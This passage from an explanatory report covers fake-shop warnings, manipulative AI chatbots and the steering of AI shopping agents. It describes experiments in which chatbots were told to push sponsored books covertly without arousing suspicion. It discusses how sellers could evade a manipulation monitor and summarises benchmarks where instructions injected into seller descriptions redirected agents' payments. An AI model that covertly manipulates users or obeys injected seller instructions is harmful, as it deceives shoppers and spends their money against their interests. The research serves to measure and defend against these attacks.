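Scores from phishing tests are therefore a poor guide to protection from fake shops. In AV-Comparatives' *Anti-Phishing Comparative Test* (2025), which at least three vendors supported, the best security products blocked 95% of 250 phishing addresses in November 2025. Edge blocked 65%, and Chrome blocked 41%, down from 70% at the start of the year. Firefox blocked 74% even though it also uses Google's Safe Browsing list, so the scores depend on more than the quality of the list. Chrome may have recovered since, as a technology blog's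 *Microsoft Edge* (2026) reports that it scored 72% in the same lab's January 2026 test. The leading security products still blocked at least 94% in August 2026, according to TechRadar's *NordVPN's antivirus tool blocks 94% of phishing sites in latest independent test* (2026).

AV-Comparatives' test of fake shops, from November 2024, was less encouraging. Only a few of the products offered good protection, and most seemed to rely entirely on blocklists. The lab took its 500 new test sites from public lists where they had appeared for more than a month, but many products still missed them. The ScamAdviser browser extension flagged fewer than 6% of the fake shops, although the company's website rated at least 81% of them as suspicious. The fault seemed to be in the extension, and its users would have had no way to notice.

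### When people ignore warnings

A warning protects only people who heed it. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, found that many people do, though security experts had assumed that hardly anyone did. In anonymous usage data covering more than 25 million Firefox and Chrome warnings, people clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They also clicked through a third of Firefox's SSL warnings, which appear when the browser can't confirm that its connection to a site is secure, and 70% of Chrome's.

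Clicking through a warning isn't always a mistake, since the warning may be wrong, and the data don't show whether the site harmed the people who clicked through. The design of a warning makes a large difference to whether people follow it. When Google redesigned Chrome's SSL warning to make the safe choice more prominent, the share of people who followed the warning rose from 37% to 62%.

These figures are more than a decade old and may not apply to warnings about shops. Someone who has just found half-price headphones is more likely to want the warning to be wrong than someone who lands on a page full of malware. If Chrome blocks 26.7% of fake shops after a week and a quarter of shoppers click through the warnings, the warnings stop roughly 20% of would-be victims. Even if every shopper obeyed them, that would rise only to 26.7%, so better detection could help much more than better warnings.

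### How fraudsters get around warnings

Warnings cover phishing better than other scams, which gives fraudsters a reason to stop asking for passwords. *Anansi* (2026), for example, found 135 websites used in job scams, and Safe Browsing listed only 15.6% of them. The sites contained no malicious code and looked like those of ordinary employers.

Some scam texts contain no link to check. They ask only for a reply, and the fraud follows in conversation. The tests in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* show that link checkers and text classifiers systematically miss these messages.

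One way fraudsters make fake shops look established is to take over expired web addresses with a good reputation on Google, according to research by the security company SRLabs that AV-Comparatives describes. This defeats tools that look for newly registered addresses and helps the shops appear high in search results. *Uncovering Black-hat SEO based fake E-commerce scam groups from their redirectors* (2025) reports 1,118 possible groups among the fake shops that a national cybercrime centre in Japan recorded between May 2022 and the end of 2024. Several of these groups had adopted a newer scam based on refunds.

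Scammers try to get victims to switch off their phone's defences. Android already blocked some risky actions during calls, such as installing untrusted apps. Sharma (2026), in *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates*, reports that in December 2026 Google also stopped users from opening developer settings while talking to an unknown caller, because scammers were persuading people to change them. Scammers also persuade people to enter a code that forwards their calls, which lets the scammer intercept one-time passwords. Android now shows a warning before such a code takes effect.

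It's hard to prove that better warnings caused any of these changes. Fraudsters may have moved to text conversations because AI made them cheap to run, or taken over old addresses mainly to rank higher in searches. But each method avoids something the existing tools look for.

### When a warning hits an honest shop

A new honest shop can look a lot like a fake one. Its web address is a few weeks old, its photographs come from the manufacturer, hardly anyone has mentioned it online, and it may be selling at a discount to attract its first customers.

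Published tests rarely include such shops. AV-Comparatives found no false alarms among 100 legitimate shops in 2024, but it had chosen popular ones. In its 2025 phishing test, the browsers flagged none of the 250 clean addresses, which is still compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 1.2%.

Kaur and colleagues' results show that an agent's false-alarm rate depends heavily on which legitimate sites it checks. In the laboratory, their agent wrongly flagged 47 of 1,500 legitimate sites, or 3.1%. At that rate, it would have raised about 17,000 false alarms on the half a million sites it visited in October, but it raised only 12. Most new websites aren't shops and look nothing like a scam, whereas the researchers chose the laboratory sites from the lines of business that scammers imitate. The October rate describes websites in general, so a small online shop may face a rate closer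 to the laboratory's 3.1%.

Suppose a shop has 200 visitors a day and six of them buy $80 headphones. If a browser shows every visitor a warning and three quarters turn back, the shop loses about $360 in sales a day, or $1,800 over five days. It may also have paid for the adverts that brought those visitors. Some visitors will remember the shop as a scam after the warning has gone.

The owner of a blocked site can appeal. Google accepts review requests through Search Console, its free service for website owners, and Microsoft takes reports of wrongly blocked sites. But the company that made the mistake also decides the appeal, and a shop that appears on several companies' lists has to contact each one. An owner who uses a different browser may not see the warning and may notice only a drop in sales.

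Human reviewers make mistakes too. Kaur and colleagues gave trained coders up to two minutes to judge each of 120 sites. The coders labelled four of the 60 honest sites as scams and couldn't decide on another five. They recognised only 37 of the 60 scams. The agent's reports helped them because each conclusion cited a specific page, click or search result that they could check. An honest shop could use such a report to appeal, for instance by showing that the company number the agent failed to find is in the official register.

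## Experiments with human shoppers

Steering on an honest site is harder to defend against than a scam, because the product is real and the shopper might have chosen it anyway. A scam warning only has to persuade the shopper to leave the site. Researchers can measure steering by randomly assigning people to different interfaces and comparing their choices. Three such experiments tested different defences: labelling sponsored products, warning people during a conversation, and linking to a cheaper copy of the same product.

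### How a chatbot sells a book

Salvi and colleagues recruited Americans who read e-books at least one day a week. Each person chose one title from a catalogue of 5,495, with an average price of $7.40, and expected to receive it afterwards. About 400 people took part in each of five conditions:

- a search page with the sponsored titles at the top
- a neutral chatbot that listed the sponsored title first but used the catalogue's own descriptions
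- a persuading chatbot, with instructions to push sponsored titles and never disclose this
- a persuading chatbot with labels, where participants got a warning beforehand and saw "Sponsored" next to the promoted titles
- a subtle chatbot, with instructions to persuade without arousing suspicion

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Detection score | Kept the book instead of $1 |
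|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% |
| Persuading chatbot with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% |
| Subtle chatbot | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% |

The neutral chatbot did not differ significantly from the search page, so the large effect came from the instruction to persuade rather than the chat format. The researchers found no significant differences between the five leading models of early 2026 that they used.

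The persuading chatbot rarely made false claims, and they were only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of other books. But the sponsored descriptions were 67 words longer on average, and the other books were much more likely to get caveats or a flat summary. People chose sponsored books more often when the chatbot talked down the alternatives, which predicted their choices better than praise did. This is only a correlation, because the chatbot adjusted its tactics to each conversation.

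A monitor could catch some of this by comparing the number of words and reservations in each product's description, although the subtle chatbot reduced these differences. Its descriptions of sponsored books were only 29 words longer than those of other books.

The subtle chatbot was less effective than the persuading chatbot, leading the search page by 18.3 points rather than 38.8. A monitor that caught blatant promotion might therefore help shoppers even if sellers learned to evade it, because evasion would make their chatbots less persuasive. The experiment doesn't test this directly, since the instruction to be subtle came from the researchers and not from a seller who had time to refine it.

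### What labels change

People given labels and an advance warning chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often, but the difference could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 15.2-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the experiment doesn't show that labels are useless. But even a 15-point reduction would leave 46% of people choosing a sponsored book, about twice the share on the search page. The comparison is also flawed because the group without labels took part in January 2026 and the group with labels in February.

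Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label but didn't treat it as a reason to doubt the chatbot's arguments. The label identified one book as sponsored but didn't flag the lukewarm descriptions of the other four. Some chatbots presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. It's also possible that people understood the label and didn't mind, since a sponsored book can still be good.

Labels can change decisions that involve much more money. *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, describes a field experiment with 152,634 users of an Asian car sales site, where the average car cost about $62,000. Some users saw a summary of a car's strengths and weaknesses, drawn from its reviews. Adding the label "AI-Generated" raised the rate of requests for a dealer appointment from 2.5% to 3.0%, but purchases fell from 70 to 38 in groups of similar size.

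The researchers think people assume an AI has processed many reviews, so they take both the strengths and the weaknesses more seriously. When the summary listed only strengths, the label made almost no difference to purchases, with 87 in the labelled group and 85 in the unlabelled one.

This label discloses who wrote the summary, not who paid for it, so the result doesn't settle whether "Sponsored" labels work. The label reduced sales when the summary was balanced but not when it was one-sided, so labelling AI text may give sites a reason to leave out a product's weaknesses.

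### How the researchers measured detection

After choosing a book, Salvi and colleagues' participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who answered yes then ticked the books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of ticked books that were sponsored, or zero for anyone who answered no. It resembles precision more than recall, because someone who ticks one sponsored book and overlooks two others still scores 100%.

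With the persuading chatbot, 22.3% of people reported bias, and on average 80.1% of the books those people ticked were sponsored. Most people who noticed the persuasion could therefore identify what the chatbot was promoting, but few noticed it. On the search page, 11.7% reported bias, but only 24.4% of the books those people ticked were sponsored, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Some reports of bias probably reflect a general distrust of shopping sites.

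The labelled chatbot's score of 35.1% may understate how many people knew which books were sponsored. Everyone in that group had read a warning and seen labels, yet only 39.9% reported bias. Some of the others may have known which books were sponsored but not thought of open advertising as "bias".

### Would they rather have a dollar?

A sponsored book may still suit the shopper, so Salvi and colleagues tested how much people valued their books by offering them $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions. The researchers conclude that the chatbots truly convinced people, reasoning that those pushed into an unwanted choice would have taken the dollar more often.

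The researchers then told everyone which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions, including the one with labels. It fell by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and by a non-significant 1.2 points with the search page. Of the roughly 152 people who had kept a book after talking to the persuading chatbot, 26 (17%) now took the dollar, compared with 10 of about 133 (8%) on the search page.

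The cash test is weak evidence of whether the books suited their readers, because a sales pitch that makes a book sound better than it is will also make people less willing to swap it for cash. Most people also placed little value on the books. About two thirds preferred $1 to a book that retailed for several times as much, and in a pilot almost everyone took $2. Asking people a month later whether they had read and enjoyed the book would have been a better test.

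### Warnings during a conversation

A label stays the same whatever the chatbot writes, whereas a monitor can react to each message. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested a monitor of this kind with 150 Americans. Each participant used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and then to research a work presentation about social media. The researchers had scripted the chatbot to use a dark pattern in 10 of its 28 replies. There were five kinds:

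- flattering the user
- favouring one brand or product
- claiming human feelings or memories
- slipping in a topic the user hadn't raised
- encouraging something harmful, such as sharing clients' names in a presentation

The user made a choice after each of these replies. The compliance rate is the share of these choices that followed the chatbot's suggestion. In one case, the chatbot called a hotel "a boutique gem" but described a cheaper, better-rated hotel nearby in a single plain sentence. Both hotels were real, and users could look up their ratings.

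A separate AI model read every exchange. When it detected a dark pattern, an animated dog beside the chat barked and displayed the suspected tactic with a question for the user to think about. One group could dismiss this warning, while another had to type a reply before continuing. Two other groups got a briefing on the five tactics before they started, and one of these also had to write an example of a manipulative message. Each group had 30 people.

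| Defence | Compliance rate | Manipulative replies that users flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning, dismissable | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning, written reply required | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable warning reduced compliance significantly. The published averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 28 points for the 18-point reduction, so the warning probably helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. When choosing a hotel, 15 of the 30 people without a defence (50%) picked the worse, more expensive one, compared with four of the 30 who saw dismissable warnings (13%).

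The researchers expected that requiring a written reply would work best, because making people stop and think had reduced overreliance on AI in some earlier studies of one-off decisions. It had no detectable benefit here. They suggest that writing a reply may use up the attention people need to examine the chatbot's message, but they didn't measure attention. The difference between the two kinds of warning was not significant, so the data don't show that a compulsory reply makes a warning worse.

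Compliance is an imperfect measure of harm, because someone who accepts a sensible suggestion after a compliment counts as having complied with manipulation. Compliance was highest for flattery, at 77%, and only 29.3% for favouritism towards a brand, the tactic closest to ordinary sales talk. The researchers also counted unanswered questions as non-compliance, which affected 54 of the 300 choices at the very end of a task. If people who saw warnings skipped more of these questions, the warnings would look more effective than they were.

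### How often the monitor was right

In the group with dismissable warnings, the monitor raised an average of 4.07 alerts per person on replies that the script marked as neutral, and missed 1.27 of the 10 scripted dark patterns. Its error rates follow from these figures:

- correct alerts: 10 − 1.27 = 8.73
- recall: 8.73 / 10 = 87%
- false positive rate: 4.07 / 18 = 23%
- precision: 8.73 / (8.73 + 4.07) = 68%

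About a third of the alerts were therefore wrong according to the script. But the script was only a plan for the replies, which a language model wrote during the conversation. The model sometimes failed to produce the intended manipulation and could also produce unplanned manipulation.

To check whether the replies followed the script, two researchers read 150 of them without knowing what it called for. Each found a dark pattern in 45 of the 51 replies that should have contained one, and in two of the 99 that should not. At those rates, an average conversation would be missing about one scripted dark pattern and contain fewer than 0.5 unplanned ones. The monitor's true precision was between about 59% and 71%, depending on how these mismatches coincided with the alerts. Mismatches between the script and the replies can explain only a small part of the four false alerts.

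Precision would be much lower in ordinary use, because the chatbot in the experiment was manipulative in more than a third of its replies. If only one reply in 28 were manipulative, about one in eight alerts would be correct at the same recall and false positive rate.

The researchers chose the monitor's model from nine candidates because it agreed with the script on 92% of replies in a trial, but agreement fell to about 80% during the experiment.

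### When the monitor is wrong

False alerts matter most if they lead people to reject good advice. The evidence on this comes from a related tool. In *Feeling the Facts*, Gupta, Aritonang and colleagues (2026) gave 34 people a smartwatch that vibrated and displayed a short correction when a video contained a false claim. The clips came from an existing collection of fact-checked videos, and the watch only simulated fact-checking. People judged claims more accurately with the watch than without it, and did more to verify them. But they also relied on the watch when it was wrong, both when it marked a true claim as false and when it gave no alert for a false one.

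If the monitor flags an honest recommendation, the shopper might buy a worse pair of headphones instead. If it raises no alert, the shopper might take that as approval and be less careful than someone without a monitor, who knows that nobody is checking.

The Watchdog experiment can't show whether this happened, because its compliance rate covers only the choices that followed scripted manipulation. The rate may have dropped 18 points because the warnings helped people spot bad suggestions, or because nearly 13 alerts in 28 replies made them suspicious of everything the chatbot suggested. General suspicion would also have led people to reject more of the chatbot's good suggestions. Comparing the choices users in each group made after neutral replies would help to separate the two explanations.

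Asking a question instead of giving a verdict might limit the damage from false alerts. The dog never called a suggestion bad, and users could check the hotels' ratings themselves. Gupta and colleagues' watch told people that a claim was false, which leaves less room for doubt.

### Noticing and resisting

The two chatbot experiments don't support the idea that a defence works by making people aware of manipulation so that they resist it. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, labels nearly doubled the share of participants who reported bias but had little effect on what participants chose. Dismissable warnings in the Watchdog experiment changed choices without any detectable increase in awareness.

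Participants in the Watchdog experiment could flag any message they thought was manipulative, and the researchers had chosen flagging as their main measure before they began. Of the 150 participants, 120 flagged no manipulative replies. The two groups that got a briefing flagged the most, but the differences were not statistically significant. Participants afterwards rated how present dark patterns had been on a scale from 1 to 7, and all five groups averaged between 3 and 4.

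Flagging may underestimate what people noticed, because clicking a flag didn't help them plan their trip. People in the two warning groups had even less reason to click, because the dog had usually pointed out the problem already. The questionnaire results are harder to dismiss, since reporting what they had noticed took people no extra effort. With 30 people per group, though, the experiment could have missed small differences in both measures.

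Individuals who noticed more manipulation also did not always resist it better. People who did better on a test of recognising false news headlines flagged slightly more messages but complied just as often. Those who trusted AI more complied more and reported less manipulation, but participants answered the trust questions after the task, which may have influenced their answers. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which people who recognised that an assistant was steering them still often chose the promoted option.

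A shopper who notices that a chatbot is pushing one pair of headphones may still reasonably conclude that they are the best pair available. To resist the recommendation, the shopper needs a reason to think the product is worse than others, or at least a good alternative to it. The hotel choice offered both, since there was only one other hotel and its rating and price were easy to check. That may be why compliance with brand favouritism was so low.

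A defender should therefore be judged on what its users buy as well as on what they notice. But a tool that changes people's choices without their knowledge is a form of influence too. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call their monitor a second layer of persuasion and want independent auditors to check such tools.

### Offering a better option

A defender can also find the better product for the shopper. In an experiment published in October 2025, 1,608 people bought real gift cards in an online marketplace with $15 from the researchers. Some sellers used drip pricing, which means adding compulsory fees during checkout, like the $6 "service" fee on the headphones. The researchers tried 33 versions of the starting and final prices. They also gave some randomly chosen people an automated assistant that pointed out and linked to a cheaper offer for the same gift card.

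Drip pricing raised the average price people paid for the same card by about 10% at most fee levels above a certain point, and by 13% at its peak. The assistant cut the share of shoppers who overpaid by 63%. For example, if 40 out of 100 shoppers would overpay without the assistant, about 15 would overpay with it.

The gift card result is easy to interpret because nobody gains by paying more for an identical card, whereas someone who chooses a sponsored novel may love it. The effect of hidden fees is also consistent with a field experiment at the ticket marketplace StubHub, where people spent about 21% more when fees appeared only at the end (Foy, 2021, *Massive experiment shows why ticket sellers hit you with last-second fees*). The gift card figures compare prices for the same item, but the StubHub figure measures total spending, so it may include people who chose more expensive seats.

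The assistant also changed the seller's most profitable strategy from drip pricing to transparent pricing. As a simplified example of how this can happen, suppose a card costs the seller $8. At an honest price of $10, 50 out of 100 shoppers buy it and the seller earns $100. If the seller advertises a lower price and adds fees that bring the total to $11, 40 shoppers buy it and the seller earns $120. If an assistant then diverts 63% of those buyers to a cheaper offer, about 15 sales remain and the seller earns $45.

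In this example, drip pricing remains more profitable until about 27% of shoppers use the assistant. Below that share, the assistant protects its users but gives the seller no reason to stop drip pricing.

People who encountered drip pricing rated the marketplace as less trustworthy, even though the sellers had set the fees, and the assistant lowered their trust somewhat further. A marketplace might respond by banning hidden fees or by trying to keep such assistants out.

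### Labels, warnings and alternatives compared

The defences differ in how much work they leave to the shopper.

| Defence | Effect | What the shopper still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label and advance warning | Sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, possibly by chance | Discount the chatbot's arguments and judge the other books |
| Dismissable warning | Compliance fell from 71.7% to 53.7% | Decide whether the suggestion is bad and what to do instead |
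| Link to a cheaper identical item | The incidence of overpayment fell by 63% | Follow the link |

This pattern suggests that a defender should offer a specific alternative when it can. However, the percentages measure different things in different settings, and no group faced the same manipulation with each of the three defences. The gift card assistant also had the easiest task, because it had the single right answer.

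On a real marketplace, a defender can do something similar when another shop sells the same model of headphones for less, provided it counts delivery in the price and checks that the shop is genuine. This is harder when the shopper wants to know which model suits them best, because a link to a "better" pair then depends on the defender's judgement. A company that earns commission on the link has a reason to bias that judgement.

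Shoppers can still ignore a link, just as they can ignore a warning. Letting an agent make the purchase avoids that problem, but sellers can steer agents too.

### Low stakes, repetition and sellers who adapt

None of these participants risked much of their own money. The e-books were free, nobody had to stay in the worse hotel, and the researchers funded the gift cards. If people are more careful when making an $80 purchase, steering would harm them less and a defence would help them less. But StubHub's customers were spending their own money, and hidden fees still led them to spend more.

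Each experiment also lasted only one session, with a tool that participants had never used before. A barking cartoon dog is hard to ignore when it is new, but its effect might fade. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which people paid less and less attention to repeated security warnings, although changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline. The dog gave almost 13 alerts in a session of 30 to 40 minutes, many of them false, so users might soon mute it. Repeated use could also help if people learned which alerts to trust. Measuring these effects would require a trial lasting weeks or months.

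None of the sellers adapted to the defence either. The Watchdog chatbot followed the same script whether or not a monitor was running, but a real seller could download the monitor's model and practise against it. The result might resemble Salvi and colleagues' subtle chatbot. After one change to that chatbot's instructions, people noticed its persuasion about as rarely as they reported bias on an ordinary search page, and 40.7% of them still chose a sponsored book.

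## Benchmarks of AI agents that shop for people

When a shopping agent makes the purchase, sellers and marketplaces can try to manipulate the agent instead of the shopper. Researchers test agents in simulated shops to measure how often such manipulation would succeed.

### The same shop with and without steering

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tests shopping agents in nine simulated marketplaces modelled on real sites for lodging, general retail, groceries, freelance services and other purchases. In a typical task, a user wants a laptop under $1,000 with the lowest weight and the longest battery life. Exactly one product in the catalogue meets every requirement and is the best on every attribute the user mentioned, so the agent doesn't have to weigh one attribute against another. The agent can search, compare and check out in any way, but its purchase counts as optimal only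 if it is that product.

Every task runs in two versions of the marketplace with the same products, prices and facts. The control version has no steering. The steered version uses eight common methods to promote a random selection of products that never includes the best one. Nothing on the site is false, and the agent can find every charge before paying. Any difference in results therefore comes from how the site presents the products.

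Five AI models from different developers attempted 52 tasks three times in each version. They bought the best product in 78.6% of control attempts but only 17.3% of steered ones. Even the strongest, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a low reasoning setting, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. Most of the lost purchases went to products the site promoted. Each task had about 70 products, and agents bought one of the six most heavily promoted in 1.3% of control attempts and 62.8% of steered ones.

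The researchers also switched on one method at a time in the general retail marketplace, where GPT-5.6 Sol had bought the best product in all 60 control attempts.

| Steering method | How it works | Best product bought |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsored placement | Labelled slots near the top of the results | 63.3% |
| Preferential ranking | A default order that favours promoted products | 75.0% |
| Drip pricing | Part of the cost appears later | 83.3% |
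| Defaults and bundling | Add-ons or upgrades already selected | 90.0% |
| Promotional framing | Discount badges and reference prices | 93.3% |
| Friction | Extra steps to reach or correct some choices | 95.0% |
| Trust signals | Badges and more prominent ratings | 96.7% |
| Scarcity and popularity | Messages about low stock or high demand | 98.3% |
| All eight together | | 51.7% |

The two methods that control what the agent sees first caused the largest losses. Friction, trust signals and scarcity messages each caused a loss of only one to three purchases out of 60, which could be chance. The losses from the eight methods used separately add up to 105 percentage points, but the combination caused a loss of only 48, so the methods largely exploit the same weaknesses.

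### Three ways to miss the best product

To identify those weaknesses, Li and colleagues reviewed 200 randomly chosen attempts and then ran an experiment on each suspected cause.

Agents often stop searching after finding a few acceptable products. In one experiment, researchers moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Before the move, agents opened its page in 45 of 60 attempts and never bought it. Afterwards, they opened the page in all 60 and bought the product in 48. Because agents had usually opened the page even before the move, greater visibility alone does not explain the increase in purchases.

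This habit does the most harm in a large shop. For a harder set of five tasks, the researchers expanded each catalogue to 2,112 products on 88 pages. GPT-5.6 Sol, now on a high reasoning setting, bought the best product in 90.0% of control attempts and in none of the 50 steered ones. It stopped on the first page every time, although it could have sorted or filtered the results.

Agents also set priorities that the user didn't state. Someone who asks for a light laptop with a long battery life hasn't said which matters more. When the researchers swapped the order of two such preferences, the agent usually bought whichever inspected product was best on the preference mentioned first. It did so in 45 of 50 attempts with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. The experiment shows that agents fill gaps in a request with irrelevant cues, but not that a marketplace can supply those cues, because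 the word order comes from the user.

Finally, agents commit to a purchase before they have the facts right. A search page might list a laptop at $899 when the version with the memory the user asked for costs $1,050. When only this kind of drip pricing was switched on, a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Terra, bought the drip-priced product in 35 of 60 attempts. In other cases, agents found the best product but rejected it because they had misread or forgotten a fact. Most often, they confused the list price with the full price.

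### Stronger models and a better procedure

Newer models resist steering better. In the general retail marketplace, which has 70 products, GPT-5 and its predecessors scored at or near zero with all eight methods on. On a low reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 scored 11.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51.7%. More reasoning raised Sol's score to 90.0%, while GPT-5.5 levelled off at about 50%. But on the same high setting, Sol scored zero in the large shop, where it did not look beyond the first page of 2,112 products.

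Li and colleagues then added two steps to the harness, the software that shows pages to the model and carries out its actions. Before browsing, the model turns the request into a fixed list of requirements, preferences and any priorities the user stated. Before buying, it can use a verification tool to check whether it has covered enough of the catalogue and whether a missing fact could change the choice.

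The researchers compared this harness with an ordinary one, and with an ordinary one plus written advice to search widely and verify before buying.

| Set-up | GPT-5.6 Terra, general retail | GPT-5.6 Sol, large shop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harness | 11.7% | 0% |
| Ordinary harness with written advice | 30.0% | 13.3% |
| New harness | 66.7% | 80.0% |

The agent took almost twice as many steps as usual with written advice and 2.3 times as many with the new harness, so the extra steps alone explain little of the gain. In the large shop, most of the gain came from the verification tool. The agent reached 66.7% with the tool but without the list, and 6.7% with the list but without the tool.

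The 80% success rate is uncertain because it comes from 12 successes in 15 attempts at five tasks. The harness also suits this benchmark unusually well. Its instructions tell the agent to go through every option and discard any product that another one beats or matches on every criterion. In these tasks, that leaves exactly one product. Someone who wants headphones that are cheap, light and good at blocking noise would still have many candidates, and the procedure offers no way to choose among them.

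A shopper who doesn't trust the company behind a commercial agent might prefer to run a small open model on their own computer. One such model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 4.2% with the new harness. After training on examples of the procedure, it scored 22.9%.

### Position, badges and sales claims

Most purchases have no single right answer. Allouah and colleagues studied such purchases by shuffling eight products on a page and measuring how often three models from 2025 chose each product in each position. All three favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the left column and Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle ones. A product that Claude chose 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner would be chosen about five times as often in the middle of the top row. After an update, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top, a change that a shopper using it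 would have no way of knowing about.

An "Overall Pick" badge also had a large effect. If a model would otherwise choose a product 10% of the time, the badge raised that to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. A "Sponsored" tag lowered the 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%.

Agents penalised sponsored products in the study by Allouah and colleagues, which randomised the sponsored tag and the position separately. Sponsored placement was the most damaging method in CAVEAT, but there a sponsored product got both the tag and a place near the top. The tag slightly lowers a product's chance of being chosen, and a place near the top raises it much more, so sponsored placement can still sway an agent that distrusts advertising labels.

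Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the monetary value of sellers' claims. They showed a model two matched pairs of headphones or two matched coffee machines and added one sentence, such as a claim about popularity, to one description. Then they raised that product's price. The sentence's price-equivalent is the smallest percentage increase over the other product's price at which the model recommends the product with the added sentence no more than half the time.

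At equal prices, six kinds of claim each won at least 95% of recommendations, so they would look about equally strong in an ordinary test. But their price-equivalents, meaning the price difference each claim could offset, ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or from $1.28 to about $17 on $80 headphones.

A model may have good reason to pay more for a product "chosen by over 10,000 customers", if the claim is true. But it has no such reason to pay more for a product that nine in ten buyers keep than for one that one in ten returns, because the two descriptions contain the same information. This pair still produced one of the largest premiums.

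Buecheler and colleagues also found that the agents strongly preferred whichever product came first. Swapping the order in half of the trials can hide this preference, because an agent that always chooses the first product will choose each one 50% of the time. Many of the models in this study are old, including its main one, GPT-4o, so the exact premiums may not apply to current agents.

### False claims and inserted instructions

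Sellers can also lie to an agent or try to give it orders through prompt injection, which means placing text where an AI model will read it so that the model treats it as an instruction. A language model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text. Developers train models to follow only the user, but this format doesn't guarantee that they will. Shopping agents are especially exposed because they have to read descriptions, reviews and messages that sellers wrote, and may have permission to spend money.

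*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of attack in a simulated market where customers' AI agents searched for, messaged and paid the AI agents of restaurants and building contractors. In some runs, a business's description included false awards and certificates, invented evidence of popularity, scare stories about competitors, or instructions to the customers' agents. The researchers then counted the payments to that business.

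Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, although Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the more forceful inserted instructions. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Inserted instructions often redirected all of their payments to the manipulative business, and fake credentials and popularity claims also led the two small models to pay it.

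All of the models also tended to accept the first offer they received, a weakness that a seller could exploit without deception by responding faster. First offers won between 60% and 100% of the time, and third offers hardly ever won. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a seller a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Even Sonnet 4.5, the model that best resisted lies, accepted the first offer every time in some conditions.

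When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the value customers got from their purchases fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

### Dark patterns that trap agents

Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) compared agents directly with people in *DECEPTICON*. They assembled 700 web tasks that each contained a dark pattern, such as a pre-ticked box or a confusing question about privacy. Of these tasks, 600 used pages generated with AI and 100 used saved copies of real pages. An agent or person could always avoid the trick and still complete the task. The table shows how often each kind of trick worked on the generated pages.

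| Dark pattern | GPT-5 | OpenAI o3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking in costs or items | 62.5% | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Urgency | 76.8% | 50.0% | 22.7% |
| Misdirection | 50.9% | 56.3% | 23.3% |
| Social proof | 88.6% | 60.0% | 17.7% |
| Obstruction | 95.9% | 85.7% | 44.0% |
| Forced action | 65.0% | 66.7% | 33.8% |
| All | 70.8% | 59.6% | 31.0% |

People and agents were about equally bad at noticing items or costs that a site had added. They differed most on social proof, such as messages about how many other people are buying a product.

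AI-generated pages may differ from real ones, but the gap between agents and people was similar on the 100 real pages. Dark patterns on those pages worked on the main agents 55% to 71% of the time, compared with 33% for people.

Cuvin and colleagues also found that larger models and more reasoning could make agents more vulnerable, the opposite of the result in CAVEAT. With Qwen-2.5-VL, for example, dark patterns worked on 38.5% of the smallest model's attempts and 73.7% of the largest's. This is partly because weak agents fail before they reach the dark pattern. The smallest model completed only 11.7% of tasks, so in about half of its attempts it neither finished the task nor fell for the dark pattern.

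Reasoning sometimes did harm. On a low reasoning budget, Gemini 2.5 Flash dismissed an urgent pop-up for an air fryer as marketing. With a much larger budget, it closed the pop-up but later treated it as a possible sign that the product was good, and bought the air fryer. In CAVEAT, reasoning helped GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, which are newer than any model in this test.

The researchers tried two defences. Describing dark patterns in the agent's instructions reduced the patterns' success rate by an average of 12%. A guardrail, which uses a second AI model to inspect the page and flag what the agent should avoid, reduced it by 28.6%. Agents completed 23.4% of tasks with no defence, 42.6% with the instructions and 58.3% with the guardrail.

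However, the guardrail test assumed a perfect detector. The agent always received the warning for the right kind of dark pattern, so the figures show how much correct warnings help, not how well a real guardrail would work. Even with perfect detection, agents failed about four tasks in ten. A real detector would also raise false alarms, and because some of the warnings were instructions to pick any other item, a false alarm could lead the agent to reject the best product.

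*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that agents often put finishing the task ahead of protecting the user. Having the user supervise the agent isn't a complete answer, because the paper also found that supervision added to people's mental load and narrowed their attention.

### Why agents resist lies but not rankings

Some of these results suggest that leading models resist manipulation and others that they are easy to steer. The tests vary different things.

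| Test | What the seller or site changes | How an agent could resist | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
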